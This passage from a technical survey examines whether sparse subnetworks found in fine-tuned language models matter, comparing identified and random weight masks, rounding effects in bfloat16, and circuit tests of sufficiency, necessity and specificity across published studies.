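| Student | All weights trained | Mask from the full run | Random mask, same density |
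|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, AIME | 35.5% | 35.1% | 32.9% |
| Image-reading model, geometry | 55.7% | 54.2% | 52.3% |

The random masks scored about two points lower than the masks from the full run. Masks from a reinforcement learning run also trained successfully, though usually to lower scores than masks from distillation. These scores are the highest on each training curve, so small gaps are less certain. If the advantage is real, the next question is what the selected weights have in common.

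### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two large masks share many weights even if both are picked at random. So if two training runs change many of the same weights, those weights might be special, or the overlap might be due to chance.

Suppose one run changes a share $p$ of a model's $N$ weights and another changes a share $q$, with no connection between the positions. Each weight then has a probability $pq$ of changing in both runs, so the masks share $pqN$ weights on average. One-sided overlap is the share of one mask that also lies in the other:

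$$
\frac{pqN}{pN}=q .
$$

The expected value is simply the density of the other mask. Jaccard overlap divides the shared weights by all the weights that lie in at least one mask:

$$
\frac{pqN}{pN+qN-pqN}=\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}.
$$

Mukherjee's team used one-sided overlap, while *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Jaccard overlap to compare five versions of one 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model, which different groups had trained with different data and algorithms.

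| Comparison | Measure | By chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DPO runs with different seeds | One-sided | 36.7% | 60.5% |
| Share of a DPO mask inside a PRIME mask | One-sided | 23.0% | 59.1% |
| Share of the PRIME mask inside the DPO mask | One-sided | 12.9% | 33.2% |
| Five versions of one model, query matrices in one layer | Jaccard | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The DPO and PRIME rows describe the same shared weights. Their percentages differ because the PRIME mask is nearly twice as large as the DPO mask, but the overlap is about 2.6 times the chance level in both rows.

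The two measures of overlap are easy to confuse. Two random masks of equal density $p$ have an expected Jaccard overlap of $p/(2-p)$. When converted to Jaccard, the overlap between DPO runs with different seeds is 0.43, compared with 0.22 by chance. For the five versions of the reasoning model, chance alone would produce 0.43, because their masks are much larger. If those masks are equal in size, each contains about 60% of the weights in the query matrices, and any two share about 73% of their weights instead of the expected 60%. This excess is smaller than the one between the DPO seeds.

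All these overlaps are well above chance. But the chance level assumes that every weight is equally likely to change, which is doubtful because of the way computers store weights.

### Rounding removes small changes to large weights

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. It has only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps between them grow with the size of the number. A weight's stored value changes only when the weight has moved by at least about half a gap, which is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight's size.

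Training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, so small changes can build up there until they cross a rounding boundary. Adam, the standard training algorithm, moves most weights by roughly the learning rate at each step. With steps of 0.000003, all in the same direction, three weights would behave as follows:

| Weight | Gap between stored values | Steps until the stored value changes |
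|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0000038 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 0.00098 | 163 |

Two engineering studies from 2026 measured this rounding to find ways to send less data between computers during training. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the stored bfloat16 values stayed the same. They could predict that 95% to 98% would not change just by comparing the sizes of the weights with the largest step Adam is likely to take.

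In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted how many weights in a 30-billion-weight model changed from one update to the next. They did this for the same updates in several number formats.

| Format | Weights that changed |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| 16-bit with finer spacing (FP16) | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| 8-bit | 0.07% |

The training is identical in every row, but the "subnetwork" it changes is almost the whole model in one number format and less than a thousandth of it in another. Hu and colleagues also found that at least 98% of bfloat16 values stayed the same in each update, in models with up to 671 billion weights.

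These figures are for single updates. The changes build up over a whole run, so the finished models differ from their starting points in far more than 1% of their weights.

The same weights also tend to change repeatedly. By the tenth update, roughly three quarters of the weights that changed in a typical matrix had already changed in an earlier update. If each update changed about 0.6% of the weights at random, the figure would be no more than about 6%. Hu and colleagues describe a persistent "hot" set of weights. This set could contain the weights that matter most for learning, but it could also consist largely of small weights that cross rounding boundaries easily.

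### The size of the subnetwork depends on the measurement

The figure of 5% to 30% depends on the tolerance as well as the number format. In an appendix, Mukherjee's team recounted the changed weights with a tolerance of 0.00000001 instead of 0.00001. The changed share rose from 4% to 28% for one model and from 19% to 48% for another, but only from 31.5% to 31.9% for a DeepSeek mathematics model.

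Zhu and colleagues object to any fixed tolerance. A tolerance of 0.00001, for example, counts a weight as unchanged even if it doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002. They instead counted a weight as changed whenever its stored bfloat16 value differed after training. In the models they examined, reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged by this measure. They found that the apparent sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate.

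The subnetwork can disappear under a stricter definition of a changed weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counts a weight as changed only if it moves by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its matrix. After 200 steps of full training in a 14-billion-weight model, 0.00% of the weights had moved that far.

The training algorithm matters too. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues replaced AdamW, a common version of Adam, with plain gradient descent. On mathematics problems, the two algorithms gave similar accuracy:

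| Model | Algorithm | Weights changed | Mean score, shorter answers | Mean score, longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | AdamW | 8.7% | 55.6 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | Gradient descent | 0.01% | 55.8 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | AdamW | 8.9% | 46.0 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | Gradient descent | 0.06% | 48.6 | 56.8 |

Plain gradient descent visibly changed about 150 to 900 times fewer weights than AdamW. Most of the weights in an AdamW mask can't be necessary for this level of accuracy, since gradient descent reached it while leaving nearly all of them alone. The team attributes part of the difference to AdamW enlarging the steps of weights with small gradients, which plain gradient descent barely moves.

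### A control matched on weight size

If small weights show changes more readily, they will do so in every run. Two runs could then share many changed weights even if only weight size affected which weights showed changes. A uniform random baseline doesn't account for this, so it may be too easy to beat. This is an inference from the rounding results, since none of these studies trained a control matched on weight size or calculated its expected overlap.

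Divide the weights into groups by absolute value. Let group $b$ hold a share $w_b$ of all weights, and let the two runs change shares $p_b$ and $q_b$ of that group. If the positions within each group are random, the expected one-sided overlap is

$$
\frac{\sum_b w_b\,p_b\,q_b}{\sum_b w_b\,p_b}.
$$

The two DPO runs with different seeds each changed 36.7% of the weights. If, as an illustration, each run changed 66% of the smaller half of the weights and 7% of the larger half, the formula would give an overlap of about 60%, which is what the team observed. In that case, the sizes of the weights would be enough to explain the overlap.

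*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* provides enough data to estimate roughly how often training changes small weights in real models. In DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-weight model trained with reinforcement learning, about 30% of the changed weights were among the smallest tenth of all weights. For the model distilled from DeepScaleR, the figure was 37%. Given the fraction of all weights that each run changed, both runs changed over 60% of the smallest tenth but only 12% to 17% of the other weights.

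With just these two groups, the expected share of DeepScaleR's changed weights that also changed in the distilled model rises from 17% to about 27%, compared with an observed share of 52%. This crude division by size accounts for a little over a quarter of the gap between 17% and 52%. A finer division would probably account for more, although the changes may also overlap because one model was distilled from the other. The estimate is rough because it combines medians over matrices with totals for the whole model.

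One can build a size-matched random control by sorting the weights in each matrix by absolute value, dividing them into, say, twenty groups, and drawing at random from each group as many weights as the ticket has there. The control then has the ticket's density in every matrix and almost the same distribution of weight sizes. Training it would show whether the identified weights have any advantage beyond being small.

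Comparing the 32-bit copies would avoid the rounding problem, but almost every weight changes in those copies, so researchers would have to rank the weights by how far they moved and choose a cut-off.

Zhu and colleagues offer a fuller explanation for the overlap. They argue that each step of reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour only slightly, and that the structure of the pre-trained weights steers the updates towards particular weights. In their view, rounding then makes the pattern look sparser than it is, but it can't be the whole explanation because the training algorithm itself works with 32-bit values.

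Researchers tested this by altering a few layers of a 4-billion-weight model without changing its outputs. In one layer they rotated some of the attention matrices and reordered the attention heads, and in another they only rotated matrices. They then trained the altered model and compared which weights changed with those that changed in an ordinary run. The overlap between the two sets of weights fell to chance level in the altered layers but stayed high in the others.

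This is good evidence that the positions depend on the pre-trained weights and not on the data or the algorithm. But it doesn't show whether steering or weight size explains the overlap. Rotating a matrix mixes its entries, so different positions end up with small weights, and reordering heads moves the small weights with the heads. The overlap should therefore collapse under either explanation. Zhu and colleagues treat weight size as part of the model's structure, so the open question is how much of the overlap remains after controlling for size.

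### Twenty random masks

Adewuyi and colleagues trained only the weights selected by random masks, without first searching for a subnetwork. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights and tested them on mathematics problems and on sorting names alphabetically. Each mask selected the same share of weights from every matrix and stayed fixed for the 100 or 150 steps of training.

Nearly all of the twenty 1% masks did as well as full training. The team also trained five masks at each of several densities, choosing a learning rate for each.

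| Weights trained | Learning rate, 0.5 billion | Learning rate, 1.5 billion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | Baseline |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | As good as full training |
| 0.05% | 0.001 | 0.001 | As good or slightly worse |
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.004 | Much worse |
| 0.001% | 0.005 | 0.01 | Training collapses |

At 1% density, the best learning rate was 100 times higher than for full training, as expected from Xu and Zhang's argument about sparse masks in their work on supervised fine-tuning. Runs collapsed more often with random masks than with full training.

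The paper emphasises that successful masks had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.005. But this was true before any training took place. For two random 1% masks, the formula gives

$$
\frac{0.01\times0.01}{0.01+0.01-0.0001}\approx0.005 ,
$$

and a set of masks that all failed would have had the same overlap. The finding is that the masks worked. Their low overlap then rules out the possibility that they worked because they shared a large core of important weights.

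If all twenty random 1% masks succeeded, then with 95% confidence at least 86% of all such masks would. Good masks would therefore be common, which is strong evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning needs one particular subnetwork, at least in these models and on these tasks.

Adewuyi and colleagues did not test an identified 1% mask, such as one made up of the weights that moved furthest in a full run. It might have had little room to outperform random masks, which already matched full training at that density. The comparison would be more useful at 0.01%, where random masks fail, because an identified mask that succeeded there would clearly show that the choice of weights matters. Gong and colleagues' results in RoBERTa suggest that such a success is quite possible, since the advantage of selected weights grew as the masks shrank.

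The team explains its result with a theory about how little each step of reinforcement learning changes the model. If the changes that affect behaviour occupy only a few dimensions, and each dimension involves weights across the network, then a random sample of weights can reproduce almost any useful change. From 150 gradients in the smaller model, the team estimated that about 44 dimensions were enough.

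This makes the success of random masks plausible, but it doesn't explain the point of collapse well. At 0.01% density, the smaller model still has about 49,000 trainable weights, over a thousand times the estimated number of dimensions. The estimate also uses only 150 gradients for the whole run, so it could not have exceeded 150 dimensions. Something else, such as unstable training at high learning rates, probably sets the limit.

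### Masks that do worse

The clearest evidence that the choice of weights matters comes from Zhu and colleagues. Before training a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model, they identified two groups of its weights and used them to build masks. To find the "principal" weights, they approximated each matrix by its few strongest directions and picked the positions with the largest values in that approximation. The other group was the weights with the smallest absolute values. The table gives the mean score on four sets of mathematics problems.

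| Weights trained | Share | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

The principal weights did worst at both points. The non-principal half, which is the same size and contains exactly the weights pruned away, scored about 1.5 points higher. The mask that combined non-principal and small weights also tracked full training most closely in how far the model's behaviour moved from its starting point.

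The only random mask tested has 74% density. A random 50% mask would show whether principal weights are worse than average, non-principal weights are better than average, or both. The non-principal mask scored the same as the random one at both points with only two thirds as many weights, which suggests that its weights are somewhat better than average, assuming a larger random mask does at least as well as a smaller one.

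After 500 steps, the combined mask led its random control by 1.5 points on average, but this advantage is uncertain. Almost all of it comes from the 2024 AIME, where the combined mask scored 40.3% and the random mask 34.7%. On the other three sets, the two were within 0.4 points of each other. The AIME set has only 30 problems, and although Zhu and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each, this reduces the noise from sampling, not from training. They report one score per mask.

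Using the same learning rate for each run could also have slowed learning with the principal mask. The paper lists a rate of 0.000001 for these runs, and a mask with half the weights should need about twice that. Principal weights also tend to be large, so rounding delays the effect of changes to them for longer. Zhu and colleagues interpret the slow movement of the principal mask as blocked learning, but slow learning would look similar. After 500 steps, the principal mask was still two points below full training at step 320.

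They have other evidence that higher learning rates might not help. They compared LoRA with PiSSA, a variant that trains the principal directions, at several learning rates. PiSSA brought no clear gain and often collapsed earlier at the higher rates. But PiSSA changes whole directions rather than individual weights, so a separate learning-rate search for the principal mask would still be worthwhile.

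In the distillation experiments, masks taken from a finished run beat random masks by two points, possibly because of weight size alone. The finished-run masks contain unusually many small weights, and a mask of small weights chosen without any training came within a point of full training. A control mask matched for weight size would test this explanation.

### How many masks can work while some are bad

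The claim that many masks work is about typical masks. It is compatible with some particular masks being bad, because random draws almost never produce those.

A random 1% mask of the 1.5-billion-weight model contains about 15 million weights. If half of the model's weights are principal, then on average half of the weights in the mask are too, with a standard deviation of only about 0.01 percentage points. Any random mask drawn in practice will therefore be an almost even mixture of principal and other weights. A mask made up entirely of principal weights exists, but we would learn nothing about it from twenty random draws, or even twenty million.

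Adewuyi and colleagues' own baselines include two masks of this unusual kind, one that trains only the first layer and one that trains only the last. A random 1% mask did better than both in every model and task. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that performance depends mainly on how many weights are trained, not on which ones. All their results fit the narrower conclusion that the choice of weights matters little among masks spread evenly over the network. Their theory supports the narrower conclusion, since it relies on random sampling to reach every useful direction.

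Zhu and colleagues' principal mask was also bad only in a relative sense. After 320 steps, it scored 3.6 points below full training, a real drop but far from failure. The tables omit the starting model's scores, so they don't show what share of the improvement each mask kept.

The overlap between runs is also consistent with the success of random masks. Full training can keep changing the same weights because they are small or because the model's structure makes them more likely to change, even if training other weights would have worked as well. The overlap shows which weights tend to change when all of them are free to move, but testing whether changing those weights is necessary requires training with them frozen.

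### Evidence from larger models

Researchers have counted changed weights in very large models, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero, where Mukherjee's team found 86% of the weights unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Training experiments with masks have used much smaller models, with up to about 8 billion weights for masks taken from full runs and only 1.5 billion for random 1% masks. Adewuyi and colleagues expect their result to hold in larger models, which have more redundant weights, but they leave tests at 70 billion weights and above to future work.

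*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) provides indirect support. Gan and Isola made small random changes to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, without any training, and measured how often the models' scores improved. Improvements were steadily more common in larger models. In models of up to 8 billion weights, combining the answers of the best 50 of many random versions by vote was often as accurate as using a model trained with reinforcement learning.

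If good solutions are that common near a large model's starting weights, many different masks should be able to reach one. This is only an argument by analogy, because Gan and Isola changed every weight and tested no masks. They also found that part of the improvement came from better answer formatting. Training with a random mask could also raise scores partly by improving formatting, especially in base models that have not learned to give a final answer in the required form. A harder task might need more trainable weights or a more careful choice of them.

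In Gan and Isola's random versions, changes that improved one skill often made others worse. Two masks with the same mathematics score could likewise differ in how they affect the rest of the model. Adewuyi and colleagues suspect that random masks cause more forgetting than full training because the masks force changes onto principal weights that reinforcement learning would normally avoid, but they did not test this.

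## From a comparison of scores to a claim about which parts matter

A comparison of scores ranks a few masks at one size, on one task, with one training method. Researchers often want to go further and claim that a skill is located in a certain part of a model. This location claim from the first section usually needs a different experiment, in which researchers remove that part and test what the model can no longer do.

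### What each pattern of scores supports

The table assumes that every control is the same size as the ticket and is trained at its own best learning rate, and that the pruned-away control contains few or none of the ticket's parts. "Equal" means equal within a margin chosen beforehand.

| Pattern | Strongest conclusion | Tempting conclusion that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket above random, random above pruned-away | The method picks out better-than-average weights and discards worse-than-average ones | The ticket is the only good mask, or the place where the model stores the skill |
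| Ticket equal to random, both above pruned-away | A typical mask of this size is good enough, though the method can identify poor weights | The ticket needs the particular weights it has |
| All three equal | The method's choice makes no difference to what a subnetwork of this size can learn | Any mask would do, or the full model relies on all its parts equally |
| Ticket above uniform random, equal to layer-matched random | The ticket divides its weights well among the layers | These particular weights matter |
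| Random above ticket | For this purpose, the method chooses worse than chance | The ticket's weights have nothing to do with the task |

Magnitude-pruned BERT fits the first row, but a claim about which parts matter would still need more support. In the structured version of that experiment, whether a head survived pruning was almost unrelated to whether its attention pattern could be linguistic.

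A tie in the second row is more informative at low densities. A random mask then contains almost none of the ticket's weights, so the two subnetworks must reach the same score with largely different weights.

In the third row, retraining can hide real differences between subnetworks, as it did for BERT's structured subnetworks on MNLI. The discarded heads and blocks could learn the task about as well as the ones that were kept, even though the fine-tuned model had relied on them less.

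The last row is consistent with the results for masks of large-gradient weights in Llama models, though it looks paradoxical. Changing a weight with a large gradient strongly affects the error, so these weights matter to the task but may still be a poor choice to train.

### Sufficiency, necessity, specificity and uniqueness

| Property | Meaning | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The part alone does the task | Keep only the part | The full model, then random parts of equal size to see if this is unusual |
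| Necessity | Removing the part breaks the task | Remove the part and keep the rest | Removal of random parts of equal size |
| Specificity | Removing the part harms this task more than others | Remove the part and test several tasks | Removal of parts chosen for other tasks |
| Uniqueness | No other part would do | Look for another part that passes | Pruned-away parts, or new searches that avoid the first part |

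Most experiments in the earlier sections test whether one part of a network is sufficient to learn a task or, in grafting, to carry over a skill. If another part also succeeds, as random masks did in reinforcement learning, the first part is not the only sufficient one. However, failed controls cannot prove that a part is the only sufficient one, no matter how many are tried.

A test of whether a subnetwork is necessary needs random removals for comparison, because removing almost any sizeable part of a model does damage. WizardMath-13B, for instance, solved hardly any problems after losing a random tenth of its weights. If removing a supposed "mathematics subnetwork" of that size cut the score to zero, that would not be evidence that those weights matter more than others.

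Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build this control into their definition. They study circuits, the usual name for parts of a model that supposedly carry out a task, and calculate

$$
\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy without a random part}-\text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.
$$

The random part comes from outside the circuit and has the same number of components of each type as the circuit. Suppose a model scores 80% intact, 30% without its circuit and 65% without a random part. The circuit's necessity is (65 − 30)/80, or 44%. Ignoring the control would give (80 − 30)/80, or 63%.

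A part can be sufficient without being necessary when another part is redundant with it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input is either 0 or 1, two parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A alone always produces the right output, so it is sufficient, but it isn't necessary because B alone does the same. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help to choose between A and B, since they are the same size. An experimenter can learn more by setting each part by hand. For example, forcing B to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1. Only an explanation that includes both parts predicts the results of all such interventions.

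If the output needed both copies, each part would be necessary but not sufficient. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that corrupting parts of a working model finds every component of an "and" arrangement but misses the parallel components of an "or" arrangement, while restoring parts of a corrupted model does the reverse. Language models also have backup heads, which contribute more when the main heads are removed, so a removal test can miss a part that the model normally uses.

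### Published circuits against random ones

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied such controls to six known circuits. Engineers had built two into small models, and researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. Two of the discovered circuits are in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 117 million weights. One identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something, and the other gives a span of years an end year later than its start.

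These circuits are sets of edges, the connections between heads and MLP blocks. To build a random circuit, the team combined random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit had enough edges. To pass a test, a circuit had to be better than 90% of random circuits with 95% confidence, which meant beating at least 96 of the 100 random circuits used in each test.

In the sufficiency test, both GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two discovered circuits did better than random circuits containing 30%. Nobody retrained these circuits, so a random circuit that lacks one essential edge cannot make up for it, and even a large one can be a weak control. If edges were drawn independently, a random 90% of them would include all of a 50-edge circuit only about 0.5% of the time.

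To test whether the four discovered circuits were necessary, the team compared removing each one with removing a random circuit of the same size. Removing any of the four did more harm than removing random edges from the rest of the model, which are in effect a pruned-away control. When the random edges came from the whole model, three circuits still passed the test, but the one that fills in variable names in Python documentation failed.

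Shi and colleagues suggest that if every edge in a circuit is essential, removing a random set that happens to include a few of them does just as much damage. The explanation is reasonable in general, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it fits the documentation circuit. The main text says this circuit has no unnecessary edges, while an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges matter significantly.

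The removal method also affected the results. The team usually replaced a removed edge's signal with the signal from an altered input, such as a sentence with different names. With this method, removing the entire GPT-2 model did less harm than removing only the circuit. This oddity disappeared when they set the missing signals to zero instead. A necessity score from a single removal method is therefore fragile, even with a good random control.

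### Necessary for this task, or for every task

A part can pass a random-removal test because the model needs it for everything. Li and Subramani checked for this in five models, with six tasks ranging from addition to school science questions. They removed each task's own circuit and compared the damage with the average damage from removing the other five tasks' circuits. They found each circuit with two different methods, so there are two results for each type of component:

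| Circuits made of | Extra accuracy lost when the circuit is the task's own | Share of one example's circuit that the task's common circuit covers |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 88.6% and 78.4% |
| Single neurons in MLP blocks | 29.4 and 26.8 points | 3.9% and 4.5% |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were necessary for most tasks but hardly specific to them. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Neuron circuits were far more specific, but different examples of the same task used mostly different neurons.

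The random control for heads and blocks may have been too weak in some models. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, has 26 MLP blocks, and one of the two methods chose circuits made almost entirely of them. If a circuit in this model had about 20 components, as the typical overlap suggests, only about six blocks would have been left for the control. The leftover would again be too small, which would exaggerate how necessary the circuit is. This would not affect the specificity results, which don't use the random control.

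Even a part that matters only for one kind of task may not contribute what it seems to. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose twelve neurons in a small Qwen model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting twelve random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the twelve neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the preference barely changed. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and they showed no sign of carrying information about the particular city. Swapping values between questions revealed this, which removing random neurons could not have done. The main experiment used only ten questions, though ten new ones gave the same pattern.

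### Removing a dozen facts from GPT-2

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, tested necessity and specificity together. They looked for weights whose removal would make GPT-2 lose a small group of related facts, such as "a district is a region", and nothing else.

They froze the model and trained a mask over the weights in the upper half of its layers. The aim was to find the smallest mask whose removal would leave the model unable to complete the target facts, but still able to complete other facts and predict ordinary text as before. For a layer-matched random control, they removed the same share of weights from each module as the learned mask did.

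The table shows how much each removal raised perplexity, averaged over seven groups of facts and three random seeds. Before removal, perplexity was 162.4 on the target facts, 73.2 on other facts and 37.7 on ordinary text.

| Removed from GPT-2 small | Share of the pool | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
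| Learned neurons | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

Removing the random weights raised perplexity by 15% on the target facts and 20% on the others, about what one would expect from indiscriminate damage. Removing the learned weights harmed only the target facts, so those weights pass both tests. The learned neurons pass only the test of necessity, because removing them hurt other facts more than removing random neurons did.

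This is strong evidence about the effect of removing these weights, and the result held when the team reworded the facts. I would be more careful about saying that the facts are stored in those weights. Each group contained only 11 to 19 facts, and the search could choose from about 42 million weights. It removed roughly 600,000 of them, chosen to produce exactly the pattern in the table, whereas the random masks were not chosen that way. Running the same search on a dozen unrelated facts would be a useful control. If it worked equally well, the original result would be better evidence of the search's power than of how GPT-2 organises its knowledge.

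The subnetworks were not unique. Masks for the same facts from different seeds had a Jaccard overlap of only 3% to 4%. Chance would give about 0.7% for uniform masks of this size, and somewhat more for masks concentrated in the same modules. On three groups of facts, removing one subnetwork raised target perplexity by 379 on average, but removing the weights common to all three seeds raised it by only 8. Several nearly separate sets of weights can each be necessary, because a computation that depends on all of them can fail when any one is removed.

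Bayazit and colleagues also fine-tuned the damaged model on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and looked at 363 questions related to the removed facts. When they trained only the output layer, removing the learned subnetwork lowered the score by 14.4 points, and removing random weights lowered it by 3.2. With LoRA, the drops were 4.0 and 1.8 points. Further training evidently let the model recover or work around much of what it had lost, so the subnetwork was much less necessary for learning the task than for expressing the facts beforehand.

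### Two circuits that each do the whole task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026; not the Chen and colleagues who pruned BERT) deliberately searched for alternative circuits. After finding one circuit in GPT-2 for the task with two names, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each about 4% of the model's edges, and both solved every example with all other edges set to zero. They shared 96 edges, roughly twice as many as expected by chance.

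Removing either circuit left accuracy at about 46%, slightly below guessing. So each circuit was sufficient and looked necessary, but neither was unique. It is puzzling that accuracy fell this far when the model without the first circuit still contained 93% of the second. Either the 96 shared edges were vital or the thousands of other edges interfered once the first circuit was gone. The search had also rewarded circuits whose removal made the model fail the task, so removing a random 4% of edges is again the missing control.

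In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the 20 top-ranked edges of a circuit for animacy, the distinction between living and lifeless things, nearly eliminated the normal behaviour in every model, while removing other sets of 20 edges did much less damage. This is evidence that the top-ranked edges are necessary for the behaviour, but researchers would still need to search for a circuit without them to test whether another circuit could do the task alone. In networks small enough for researchers to check every candidate, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports many circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly.

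### Training the neurons of one language

Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, trained selected neurons to improve Llama-3.1-8B and two other models in twelve languages, including Maltese, Welsh and Nepali. They measured how often each MLP neuron was active in each language and calculated an entropy from these frequencies, which is zero if the neuron responds to only one language and highest if it responds equally to all twelve. They selected frequently active neurons with low entropy and trained only those neurons' weights, 0.2% to 1% of the model, on up to 100 million tokens of text in one language.

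Their random control trained the same number of neurons, spread uniformly over the layers. These are the results for Llama, averaged over the languages. The translation row averages the four translation tests.

| Test | Before training | Random neurons | Language neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation to and from English | 18.3 | 22.1 | 22.4 |
| Belebele, reading comprehension | 66.5 | 59.8 | 66.8 |
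| SIB-200, sorting texts by topic | 40.9 | 34.1 | 44.9 |
| General tests, such as science questions | 63.1 | 58.8 | 63.0 |

Training the selected neurons gave an average score of 33.0 across all six language tests, and training random ones gave 29.9. More than nine tenths of that gap comes from reading comprehension and topic sorting, where training random neurons made the model worse than it was before. In translation, training random neurons gave 92% of the improvement from training the selected ones. In Macedonian, random neurons scored higher than the selected ones on the language tests, 36.9 to 35.0.

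The clearest benefit of training the selected neurons is that it does less damage to the model's other abilities than training random ones. This is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence that a language resides in those neurons, because they are mostly in the upper layers and the random ones are not. Training any neurons in the upper layers might preserve the other abilities just as well, and a layer-matched control would show whether it does.

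Gurgurov and colleagues call the neurons language-specific because of when they are active. One could test specificity by training the neurons selected for Latvian on Welsh text, but none of the five baselines does this. To test whether the Welsh neurons are necessary, one would instead have to remove them and compare the loss in Welsh with the loss from removing equally many random neurons in the same layers.

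### When the excluded weights are only partly removed

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object to learned masks in general. Researchers normally test a mask by removing everything outside it completely. If the excluded weights really play no part in a task, it shouldn't matter whether they are removed completely, halfway or in any combination. With $r$ as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, the model's output should stay the same for every choice of $r$ in

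$$
\big(m+(1-m)\odot r\big)\odot\theta .
$$

The usual test removes all the excluded weights at once by setting every entry of $r$ to zero. Suppose one excluded weight adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both look irrelevant, but removing only one shifts it by 3. Bushnaq's team thinks learned masks are very unlikely to pass a test that deliberately searches for the most harmful partial removal, and therefore doubts that they reveal how the model works.

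The other half of the objection is that single weights, neurons and heads may be the wrong units. For example,

$$
\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The first matrix on the right responds to the sum of two inputs and the second to their difference. If a model uses these as separate mechanisms, no mask over the four weights on the left can separate them, because each matrix contributes half of each 2. Bushnaq's team instead splits weight matrices into simple pieces like those on the right, and trains them so that unneeded pieces can be partly removed in many combinations.

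For lottery tickets, a claim of sufficiency is about a network whose excluded weights are set to zero or frozen. If that network does the task, the claim is true, regardless of what would happen if those weights were only partly removed. An objection based on partial removal applies only when someone also claims that the mask shows which parts the original model uses.

Even then, it is a prediction that mask users can test by trying partial removals. Bayazit's team did a related check in which they enlarged the removed set in small steps, and the target facts did not come back. The alternative method isn't fully robust either. On a model with 67 million weights, its pieces held up fairly well against 20 steps of searching for a harmful removal, but after 160 steps the difference from the original model's predictions was about 30 times as large. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this and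 argue that complete robustness may not be desirable, since a search can exploit random noise in unused parts.

Ordinary random controls would not detect the cancelling weights, because they also remove everything outside the mask. Exploiting cancellation may even make it easier for a search to beat random masks. A better control keeps the ticket and restores random subsets of the excluded weights, or restores the weights at random strengths. This should reveal common cancellations but could miss rare ones. In the 67-million-weight model, for example, random partial removals raised the prediction error only from 2.71 to 2.84, although a targeted search found removals that wrecked the model.

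A random mask over weights can't show that weights are the wrong unit, because it is also made of weights. Repeating the experiment with several units is more informative. In GPT-2, masks of weights were specific to a group of facts, but masks of neurons were not. In Li and Subramani's models, circuits of neurons were specific to a task, but circuits of heads or blocks were not. Finer units don't always help, though. In one Gemma model, Li and Subramani's circuits of learned features were about as specific as those made of neurons and only slightly more consistent from one example to the next.
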